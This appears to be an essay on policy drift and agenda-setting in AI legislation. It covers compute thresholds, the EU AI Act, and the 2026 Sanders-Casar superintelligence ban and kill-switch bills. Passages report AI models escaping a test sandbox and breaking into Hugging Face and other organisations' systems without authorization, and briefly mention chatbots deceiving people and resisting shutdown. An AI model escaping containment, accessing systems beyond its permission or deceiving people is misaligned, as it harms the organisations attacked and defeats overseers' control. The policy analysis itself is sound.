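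Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, developed the concept of policy drift to explain why American social programmes protected people from a shrinking share of the risks they faced, even though most had survived attempts to cut them since the 1970s. For example, a clause in a 1974 law on employers' benefits exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed the plans themselves. Almost nobody noticed it at the time. Most plans had until then pooled the medical costs of workers at many firms, but companies now moved to their own plans, which let them escape regulation and share less risk with other firms. The clause later hindered states that tried to extend health coverage. To keep it, employers only had to stop Congress from revising it, which they did fairly easily.

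Scholars agree that drift occurs when the rules stay the same, circumstances change, and the policy's results change with them. They disagree about what people must also know or do about the resulting gap. Hacker allowed that drift could be wholly inadvertent, though he thought much of it was deliberate. By 2015 he and his co-authors were describing policies that people deliberately hold in place, and *Policy drift and its reversal* limits the term to cases in which somebody blocks an attempt to adjust a policy. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) does not require blocking, because policymakers may lack a large enough coalition for an update or have other priorities. It seems best to count neglect as drift, but not ignorance, because a legislature that knows about a gap and could close it has some responsibility for leaving it open.

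### Lag, conversion and nondecisions

A state might require a safety report on every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Developers might then find training methods that need less of it and build equally dangerous models below the limit. This is policy drift if the regulator tells the legislature and members leave the limit alone, but if nobody in government notices, the law is merely lagging behind the technology.

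Conversion is the use of an old rule for a new purpose. It requires someone to reinterpret the rule, while drift can happen when everyone leaves the rule alone. A prosecutor might use the reporting law to punish a company for misleading its investors, a use its drafters never had in mind. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the Sherman Act of 1890. Congress passed it to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing was also an illegal restraint of trade.

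If a member proposes a lower limit for the safety reports and a committee chair keeps the bill from a vote, the chair has made a nondecision. This is also drift, because the old limit stays in force while the update is blocked. Hacker made this connection when he described the mismatch between social programmes and new risks as part of the "second face" of power that Bachrach and Baratz had identified. But if nobody has asked for the lower limit, there is drift without a nondecision. Blocking a request for an entirely new law can also be a nondecision without drift, since there is no old policy to go out of date.

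Drift and conversion can also be hard to separate. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, describes a German rule that lets workplace councils depart from an industry's wage agreement only if the change benefits the worker. Some councils accepted lower pay in return for job security, though it was unclear whether this was legal. Thelen counts these deals as drift, but when employers asked the courts to rule that the same kind of deal benefited workers, she counts that as an attempt at conversion. The attempt had failed by 2009.

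Hacker and Thelen both expect drift where opponents can easily veto a formal change, but they disagree about which policies will drift. Hacker expects it in policies that leave little discretion to the people who carry them out, and Thelen in policies that leave a lot, as German wage bargaining did. Hacker's account therefore implies that drift is more likely in a numerical limit on computing power, which leaves an official almost no discretion, while Thelen's implies that it is more likely in a duty to publish a safety framework, which lets each company decide much of what goes into it.

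With definitions this loose, a researcher could find drift almost anywhere. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that earlier work had not given clear indicators for telling drift and conversion apart. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, added that a concept based on hard-to-see inaction requires strong evidence. For AI, good evidence would include an official report identifying the gap, a proposal to close it, and some record of who declined to take up the proposal.

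### The permission to do research

Policy drift requires an existing policy, and no legislature is known to have adopted one on whether to build transformative AI. The closest equivalent is the general freedom to do research that the law does not forbid. This freedom has stayed the same while AI has become much more powerful, so the default that let graduate students train programs to recognize handwriting now also lets companies try to build superintelligence.

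But the general permission to do research fits the concept of drift poorly, because drift usually means that a policy is failing at something people wanted from it. A minimum wage is supposed to keep pay above a certain level, and the 1974 law was supposed to protect workers' benefits. The freedom to do research was never supposed to limit AI, and it still protects researchers as well as it ever did. If a change in consequences were enough to count as drift, every freedom would drift whenever an invention changed its consequences.

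A written exemption in the EU's AI Act comes closer to policy drift. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer must still notify the European Commission once it knows that a general-purpose model will pass the Act's computing threshold. The exemption was meant to protect scientific freedom, and governments had already put a version of it into their draft in 2022, when a model that stayed in the laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside. By July 2026 models under test had broken into real companies' systems, so the same wording now covered a more dangerous activity. For this to count as drift, European lawmakers would also have to recognize the problem and still leave the exemption unchanged. No proposal to narrow it is known, but a few months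 of inaction is too short a time to count as neglect.

A US agency might close such a gap through conversion, by applying an old statute to new technology. Brookings' *As technology races forward, the ability to deal with it races in reverse* (2024) argues that the Supreme Court has made this much harder. In 2022 the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political importance. In 2024 it overturned a 40-year-old precedent under which judges deferred to an agency's reading of a vague law. Brookings concludes that the Court has in effect handed these decisions to the AI companies, and doubts that a Congress unable to pass a budget will take them back.

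If so, this is the situation in which Hacker expects drift, because officials can neither adapt the old rules nor easily get new ones. Brookings may exaggerate how helpless the executive had become, since the federal government halted the launch of an Anthropic model in June 2026. Also, no agency is known to have tried to forbid the development of superintelligence under an old statute and lost in court. The rulings make Congress's inaction more important but do not explain it.

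### A fixed limit on computing power

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53 that September. Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But computing power becomes a less accurate guide to danger as methods improve.

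Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the previous year's computing power to get the same result. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

A capability that took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later, so a developer could then build a model with it while staying well below California's limit. A developer who stayed just below the limit could build a model that would have needed almost 9 × 10^26 operations two years earlier.

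The assumed rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. After two years, the capability would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations if the halving time is five months and about 3 × 10^25 if it is fourteen, both well below the limit. But Epoch AI measured how well models predicted text, and the computing power needed for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, might fall faster or slower.

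Rising budgets, however, bring more models over a fixed limit. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a company that used 10^26 operations for its best model, exactly the limit, will use 1.6 × 10^27 two years later, 16 times the limit. A fixed limit keeps covering the newest models of the richest companies, and it starts to cover smaller developers as their budgets grow. It misses later models that match an older giant model's ability but need too little computation to reach the limit.

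Whether the law has drifted depends on its purpose. An unchanged limit works reasonably well if legislators wanted to watch the most capable models in existence, but less well each year if they wanted a report on every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. SB 53 shows signs of both purposes, because it applies to "frontier" developers but concerns catastrophic risks.

Lawmakers knew that these thresholds would become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the same assumed rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in about two years and one month. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate individual models below it. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions by the start of 2027 and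 every year afterwards, but only the legislature can change them. California's law is therefore more exposed to drift, but it took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to fairly call the legislature negligent.

Adjusting the limit automatically would solve this problem, but it would eventually subject many universities and small companies to rules written for the largest developers. If California's limit fell by two-thirds every year, it would be about 4 × 10^23 operations after five years, not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A legislature that knows about the gap could therefore have a good reason to leave the limit unchanged.

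Thresholds are the clearest case of possible drift in AI law, but they appear in rules on developers' conduct. An outdated threshold lets some developers avoid a safety report, but it doesn't explain why legislators never voted on whether those developers should be trying to build superintelligence.

### The legislative clock

One way to compare the pace of AI with the pace of lawmaking is to track the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks that models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80%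 of the time. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

A Congress lasts two years, after which all pending bills die. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become in that time if each rate continued.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, data since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
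| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 5.7 | 53 times |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| METR, data since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times |

At Anthropic's rate, if models could manage one-hour tasks when a Congress first met, new ones would manage 64-hour tasks when it ended, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. An unpassed bill written in the first month, with that month's models in mind, would expire when models were much more capable. Even at the slowest rate in the table, one-hour tasks would become 13-hour tasks.

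The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 over two years, mainly because they use data from different parts of a short record. The fastest covers only about two years of models, and METR later corrected its method, which reduced recent values by up to 20%. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short to test the best models properly. Most of those tasks involve software, so progress on them may be a poor guide to progress in other work, such as running a laboratory. A model's danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

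Extrapolating further soon gives unreliable results. A British parliament can last five years, enough for 15 doublings at four months each, or a factor of 32,768. Task length would grow from one hour to about 16 working years. This might happen, but a trend measured for a few years is poor evidence for it.

### The making of the EU AI Act

The AI Act shows how a legislature coped when the technology changed while it was writing a law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as recruiting staff or scoring applicants for credit. It did not mention general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Governments in the Council, which shares lawmaking with the Parliament, began to discuss these models later that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 the Parliament added separate duties for what it called foundation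 models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position, with some provisions on general-purpose AI |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position, with duties for foundation models |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament votes for the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
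| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain practices take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

More than five years passed between the proposal and the enforcement powers. At METR's slower rate, the length of tasks doubled almost ten times in that period, growing by a factor of about 900. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

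The dates suggest that slow negotiation explains only part of the delay in the EU's AI rules. Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT appeared, even though France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation shortly before the deal. About 32 months passed between the proposal and the agreement, and about another 32 between the agreement and the start of enforcement powers, so half of the delay came after the politicians had settled the main questions. Some of that second period went on formal adoption and translation, but most of it was a transition period that the politicians deliberately gave to companies and regulators.

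European lawmakers could also have put a ban on superintelligence in the Act's list of prohibited practices, which members of the Parliament added to during the negotiations. The Commission must consider every year whether that list needs to change. Lack of time can explain why the rules on general-purpose models came late, but not why nobody used the list to raise the question of development. Weak demand is a better explanation, because the campaign for a prohibition gathered strength only in late 2025, after the Act had passed.

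### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies rarely make good use of the early freedom of choice that Winner described. A technology is easy to change early on, but people cannot yet foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time they can, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1910 but had little reason to. By 1970 its residents knew about smog and road deaths, but its suburbs, shops and jobs depended on driving.

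Lawyers discuss a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", which is that technology tends to change faster than the law. It is easily confused with Collingridge's dilemma, but the two call for different remedies. A legislature could solve the pacing problem by working faster, but the dilemma would remain, because a legislature that acted within a week would still not know what the technology was going to do. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake.

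AI fits the dilemma only in part. Developers have said for years that they want to build superintelligence, and Russell, Bengio and Hinton described possible dangers before anyone had built it. Legislators therefore had more advance notice than city councils had with cars, although they could not know whether the warnings were right. The growing difficulty of change fits better. Investors, workers and local governments come to depend on continued development as companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. Lindblom would expect officials to become more reluctant to interfere with it each year. A ban would have disappointed a few companies in 2023, but by 2026 it might have made the stock market fall.

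### Whether legislatures were too slow

Legislatures can act quickly when they choose to. The British law of 1990 that limited experiments on embryos defined an embryo by reference to fertilization. On 15 November 2001 a judge ruled that the law did not cover embryos made by cloning, because cloning involves no fertilization. Without waiting for their appeal, which they eventually won, ministers introduced a short bill that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, although nobody was known to have achieved this. The bill became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

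The cloning bill had advantages that a ban on superintelligence lacks. The government wanted it, the forbidden act was easy to describe, and almost no British company stood to lose money. But these advantages are political and legal, which suggests that the speed of development alone explains little, and that a slow response usually means members disagree, do not care enough, or cannot get past the people who control the agenda.

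The pace of AI also matters less for the development question than for conduct rules. A rule about computing power or a particular kind of test can go out of date within two years. The question of whether anyone should build a machine that exceeds human ability in most fields doesn't change with each new model. A legislature could have voted on it in 2023 and again in 2026 without revising the question, though members might have changed their answers.

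Speed could still have contributed indirectly. Campaigners need years to build support, find sponsors and survive a few defeats, and faster development gives them less time before the technology exists. Legislators busy with chatbots, fraud and electricity prices also have less attention for a system that may arrive later. In that case, speed would make gridlock and low salience matter more without being a separate cause.

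*Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislatures are usually wise to wait. From the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT, it says, people have greeted inventions with wonder, then feared them, then demanded laws against them. General laws on fraud, injury and contracts already apply to new technology, and judges can adapt them case by case. Legislators who write special rules early have to guess how the technology will develop. Their rules may lock in the first designs, protect existing companies, and push researchers into other fields simply because those are less restricted.

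The article also warns of ossification, in which American agencies have to go through so many procedures to change a rule that they often leave an outdated one in place. Drift is therefore also a risk of legislating too early, since a premature law can become as poorly suited to AI as an old one. An obsolete threshold may be worse than none if it reassures people that somebody is monitoring AI.

These are strong arguments against detailed conduct rules, but they apply unevenly to a ban on superintelligence. A ban would mainly restrict large companies, so they could hardly use it to keep out small rivals. It could still protect them, because whoever had the most capable lawful model when the ban began would keep that lead. The risk of error is a more serious objection, since a mistaken ban would do harm for as long as it lasted. One argument for a ban is that the general law mostly compensates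 people after an injury, and there may be no company that could pay for the damage if developers lost control of a superintelligent system.

A temporary ban would follow Collingridge's advice better than a permanent one, because legislators could correct it as they learned more. It would also put the development question on the agenda at regular intervals. Congress has had to vote several times on the Section 702 surveillance power because the law would otherwise have expired. But an expiry date also means that inaction would end the ban rather than preserve it. If a two-year ban on superintelligence came up for renewal, a committee chair who wanted development to resume would only have to leave the bill unscheduled.

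## How superintelligence reached the congressional agenda in 2026

The fourth premise of the nondecision argument is that Congress would probably have voted on the development question if certain rules and actors had not prevented it. Some of these obstacles weakened in 2026. Voters began to care more about AI, the heads of several leading developers asked for a slower pace, and in November the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. If these obstacles had been preventing a vote, Congress should have moved closer to one as they weakened.

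### How issues get onto an agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda from the decision agenda. The governmental agenda is the list of subjects that officials take seriously at a given time, and the decision agenda is the much shorter list of subjects on which they are about to act. A bill can put its subject on the governmental agenda even if that subject never reaches the decision agenda.

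Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and concluded that problems, policies and politics form three largely separate streams. Problems are conditions that people have come to think the government should do something about. Policies are proposals that specialists refine and circulate, sometimes for decades. Politics includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring the three together, and it may soon close. On this account, most of the bills that benefit from an AI crisis will be older than the crisis, and some will fit it badly because their sponsors had something else in mind.

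Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how "focusing events" can open a policy window. A focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, but it passed a law within a year and a half of the wreck. Birkland found that such events matter most where organized groups are ready to use them as proof that existing policy has failed. He would expect a burst of bills after an AI accident, mostly aimed at the kind of failure that had just occurred.

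Baumgartner and Jones used the idea of policy images to explain how the American nuclear industry lost its friendly committee. They call the wider pattern punctuated equilibrium. Policy barely changes for years while a few committees and interest groups control it. A new image of the issue then attracts other politicians, whose attention attracts more, and policy can change greatly in a short time. For AI, the theory predicts a long period with almost no proposals to limit development, then many at once from members of different committees, but it does not predict when that will happen.

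Schattschneider argued that the losing side in a private fight has a reason to draw in spectators, because a bigger crowd may favour it, while the winning side wants to keep the fight small. If he is right, campaigners who cannot persuade a committee chair are likely to take their case to voters, and developers are likely to prefer settling matters among specialists.

### The break-ins of July and August

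In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta acknowledged a similar break-in at another company.

These incidents meet most of Birkland's conditions. They were sudden and new, and they suggested that a more capable model might cause much more harm. But they hurt only a few organizations, and the public depended on the companies involved for the news. Unlike an oil slick, which anyone on the shore can see, a model's escape may be known only to the developer and the victim. An incident-reporting law could therefore affect the development question indirectly, by making later focusing events public.

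Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill contains detailed thresholds and penalties, so they had probably begun drafting it before the disclosure. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

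Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, cites the break-ins at length. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they could not operate their systems safely, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. These promises gave campaigners an argument for a law, whereas in the economists' model of self-regulation, voluntary promises make campaigning for one less worthwhile.

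Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres before the break-ins. The U.S. Senate (2026) recorded his bill, S. 4214, on 25 March and sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill's findings, in *AI Data Center Moratorium* from his Senate office, quoted both the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. The events of the summer gave him a new argument for a moratorium he already wanted, much as Kingdon describes.

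The proposed British ban reached the Commons five days after Sanders's announcement. According to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI, which drafted the ban, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar ones. The timing may reflect an organized campaign as well as shared alarm, which would fit Birkland's finding that groups that are prepared for events benefit most from them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

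Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. On 23 September, he and Casar unveiled their bill. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

A second part of the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public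 deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The threshold is a tenth of California's. It matches the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and gives developers duties, but the American bill would make them stop. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose the assets and intellectual property involved, or a court could force them to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

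Either main part would put the development question to Congress. The pause would also reverse the default that now favours developers. A president who disliked the law could not end the pause by leaving the new department empty, because that would prolong it. This avoids the weakness of a ban with an expiry date but creates two other problems. An incompetent or hostile administration could freeze American AI for years without deciding to, and people could keep arguing about whether the department was "fully staffed".

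Opponents attacked the bill before they had its text. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). This is a stronger argument against the pause, which would delay ordinary improvements, than against the ban, unless the cures depend on a machine that exceeds people at most things. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

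Some people who fear superintelligence also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements and would use export controls to the same end, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Employees of several leading AI companies, however, endorsed the bill. One of them, an OpenAI safety researcher, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

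### What the bill would count as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition during September. The first version is in Sanders and Casar's summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the second is in the press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In each version, a system needs to meet only one of the two tests below.

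| Version | Test of ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Bill text, as Stan describes it | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

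The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters because a system that equalled people at a wide range of work would be AGI in the usual sense, and the first summary would have banned it. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day that summary appeared, and Axios reported that Greg Brockman said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could have used his remark to argue that the company was already breaking the law. The later wording leaves AGI outside the permanent ban, although the pause would still cover any AGI trained above the threshold.

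The phrase "domains or tasks" leaves room for dispute, because a test's result would depend on who chose its tasks. Suppose a test lists 1,000 short office tasks and a model beats people at 600 of them but cannot run a laboratory, manage a company or argue a case in court. The model exceeds people in most of the listed tasks but arguably in few domains.

The bill also covers what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Crowell & Moring defines superintelligence by traits that probably come from this separate list, including the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Accounts differ on the list's legal effect. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a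 warning sign for the department to watch. If the bill does ban such systems, it could cover existing chatbots, since researchers have already caught some of them deceiving people in tests.

Donald Trump confused the vocabulary further the day before the bill appeared, when he told the United Nations that his government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* comments that he seemed unaware of the term's specific meaning. His statements in favour of superintelligence may therefore refer to AI in general, which makes them weak evidence of what he thinks about machines that exceed human ability. His usage also makes the ban harder to explain to voters, who might take it for a ban on all AI. But he said he would "encourage it, not rein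 it in", and a president who holds that view of AI in general is unlikely to sign a ban on its most powerful form.

### Kill switches and the dispute over state laws

Most of the bills that followed the break-ins do not address whether anyone should build superintelligence. The table uses the test for a vote on that question to sort the main proposals of 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Position in early December 2026 | Would a vote on it answer the development question? |
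|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | In committee | Yes |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna, a California Democrat | Planned | Yes, because it would prohibit a whole class of models until safeguards existed |
| Framework to get AI "Under Control" | Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan | No bill yet | Yes, if he introduced its ban as a bill |
| S. 4214, on new data centres | Sanders | Sent to committee in March | No, because research could continue in existing data centres |
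| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu, Moran | In committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Under revision | No |

Khanna and El-Sayed both single out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Banning it would forbid one route to superintelligence. Crowell & Moring report that Khanna's version of the ban would last until Congress had put federal safeguards in place.

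The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. It would apply to a system only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of $20 million a day.

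The bill might not have applied to the break-in that helped publicize it. It excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured tests, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Kingdon's account predicts this kind of mismatch when sponsors attach an existing proposal to a new problem. Lieu, Sanders and Obernolte could also all cite the same events for very different bills, which weakens the idea that a crisis determines what legislators do.

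The FRONTIER Act's sponsors disagreed mainly over state regulation. In June, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft, the Great American AI Act, which contained the three-year override of state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Read literally, that wording would not stop a state from banning superintelligence, although a developer would probably contest that in court.

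On 19 November Trahan published an outline of her rewritten bill, which would leave stricter state laws in place and require companies to disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace some state rules, but said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. The dispute is entirely about who may set the conditions for developing AI, and all three members assume that development will continue.

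### What voters acted on in November

The November exit poll, in which 56% of voters gave weight to AI and data centres, suggests that the public had joined the fight, which Schattschneider would have advised the campaigners to hope for. But the pollsters combined AI and data centres in one answer. They also measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not what voters wanted, so someone who hoped that a data centre would bring jobs counted the same as someone who feared human extinction.

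The dozens of local measures restricting data centres show more clearly what people wanted, and a national survey from the months before the election suggests some of the reasons. The share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times's account of the survey. People worried about water and electricity may have no opinion on superintelligence.

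This result shows a problem with Schattschneider's advice. People who join a fight bring their own grievances, and the subject may change as the crowd grows. Opposition to data centres, which Sanders and Steve Bannon shared, united people who disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether superintelligence was possible. Axios notes that some critics of the companies regard the warnings of catastrophe as another form of advertising for AI.

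Voters had no ballot measure on superintelligence, so the lack of a vote does not show that they did not care about it. Some local campaigns also produced members of Congress who joined the national debate. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. If several new members took the same path, the data-centre fights would have brought a vote on AI development closer, even though few residents intended that.

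### The lame duck and January 2027

Lieu wanted Congress to pass his kill-switch bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the next Congress, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that "it can be done". By 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. There is also no known committee vote on the Sanders-Casar ban from these weeks.

Limits on chip exports advanced further than a ban on superintelligence. Lau and colleagues report that after a scandal in November over Nvidia's links to China, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to the yearly defence authorization. Kingdon would call that bill a predictable window, because Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s and members with a ready proposal know when to try to attach it. Export limits also appeal to legislators who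 see AI as a contest with China. A ban on superintelligence had neither advantage, and the scandal gave Congress another AI subject to investigate in the same month.

The proposed ban will expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September they said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both chambers, according to Common Dreams. The incoming leaders have so far made more modest plans. Hakeem Jeffries is due to become Speaker, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Besides the kill-switch bill, Lieu is drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills without sacrificing American leadership in the field.

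A ban would still have to get past committee chairs, some of whom have resisted a select committee on AI, and past the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the president's veto to stop heavy regulation and leave room only for narrow laws, which it prefers. It also warns that officials with the power to shut down models could use it against companies they dislike, and wants the government to have to persuade a judge first. That concern applies to the emergency powers in the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts, and even more to a department that could disable systems and decide which companies receive charters.

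However, an expected veto is a poor reason to avoid a vote. House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal or weaken Barack Obama's health law while he was still in office to veto the bills, because they wanted a public record of where members stood. House Democrats could hold a vote on superintelligence in 2027 for the same purpose, and a certain veto would make the vote safer because the ban would not take effect. If they do not hold one, it will more likely be because their leaders oppose a ban, the issue would divide the party, or members in close districts do not want to take a position than because of the veto.

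### Suppression or response to crisis

One reading of 2026 is that demand for restraints on AI had existed all along and reached the agenda once its opponents lost some of their control. The best evidence for this is Sanders's data-centre bill, which shows that at least one senator was pressing Congress to hold AI back months before the break-ins. There is no sign that the bill got a hearing. The other reading is that nobody had needed to suppress anything, because legislators ignored a remote danger until it looked less remote, as they do with oil spills and failing bridges.

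The order of events favours the second reading of why the ban appeared. Sanders and Casar announced it days before OpenAI and Anthropic made their September appeals, and two months before the Democrats won their majorities. At that point the same leaders still controlled both chambers, and the main change had been in the news.

The break-ins were enough to produce a bill proposing a ban and to put superintelligence on Kingdon's governmental agenda, but not on his decision agenda. Mike Johnson's opposition, the short calendar and weak support among ordinary members could each have prevented a vote, but the order of events does not explain why none took place.

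Events in 2027 will be only a rough test of the two readings, because many ordinary members will be new as well as the leaders. If a chair schedules a markup on the ban without any new incidents, the old gatekeepers will look more important than they do now. If another serious break-in comes first, it will be hard to tell whether the break-in or the change of leaders caused the markup. If no legislation advances under sympathetic chairs, even after an election in which voters said that AI mattered to them, the fourth premise will look weak.

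Congress might also pass one of the milder bills first. Kingdon observed that policy windows often close because officials believe they have dealt with the problem. A member who had just voted for a kill switch could tell worried constituents that Congress had acted, and would have less reason to vote on whether anyone should build the systems the switch is meant to stop.
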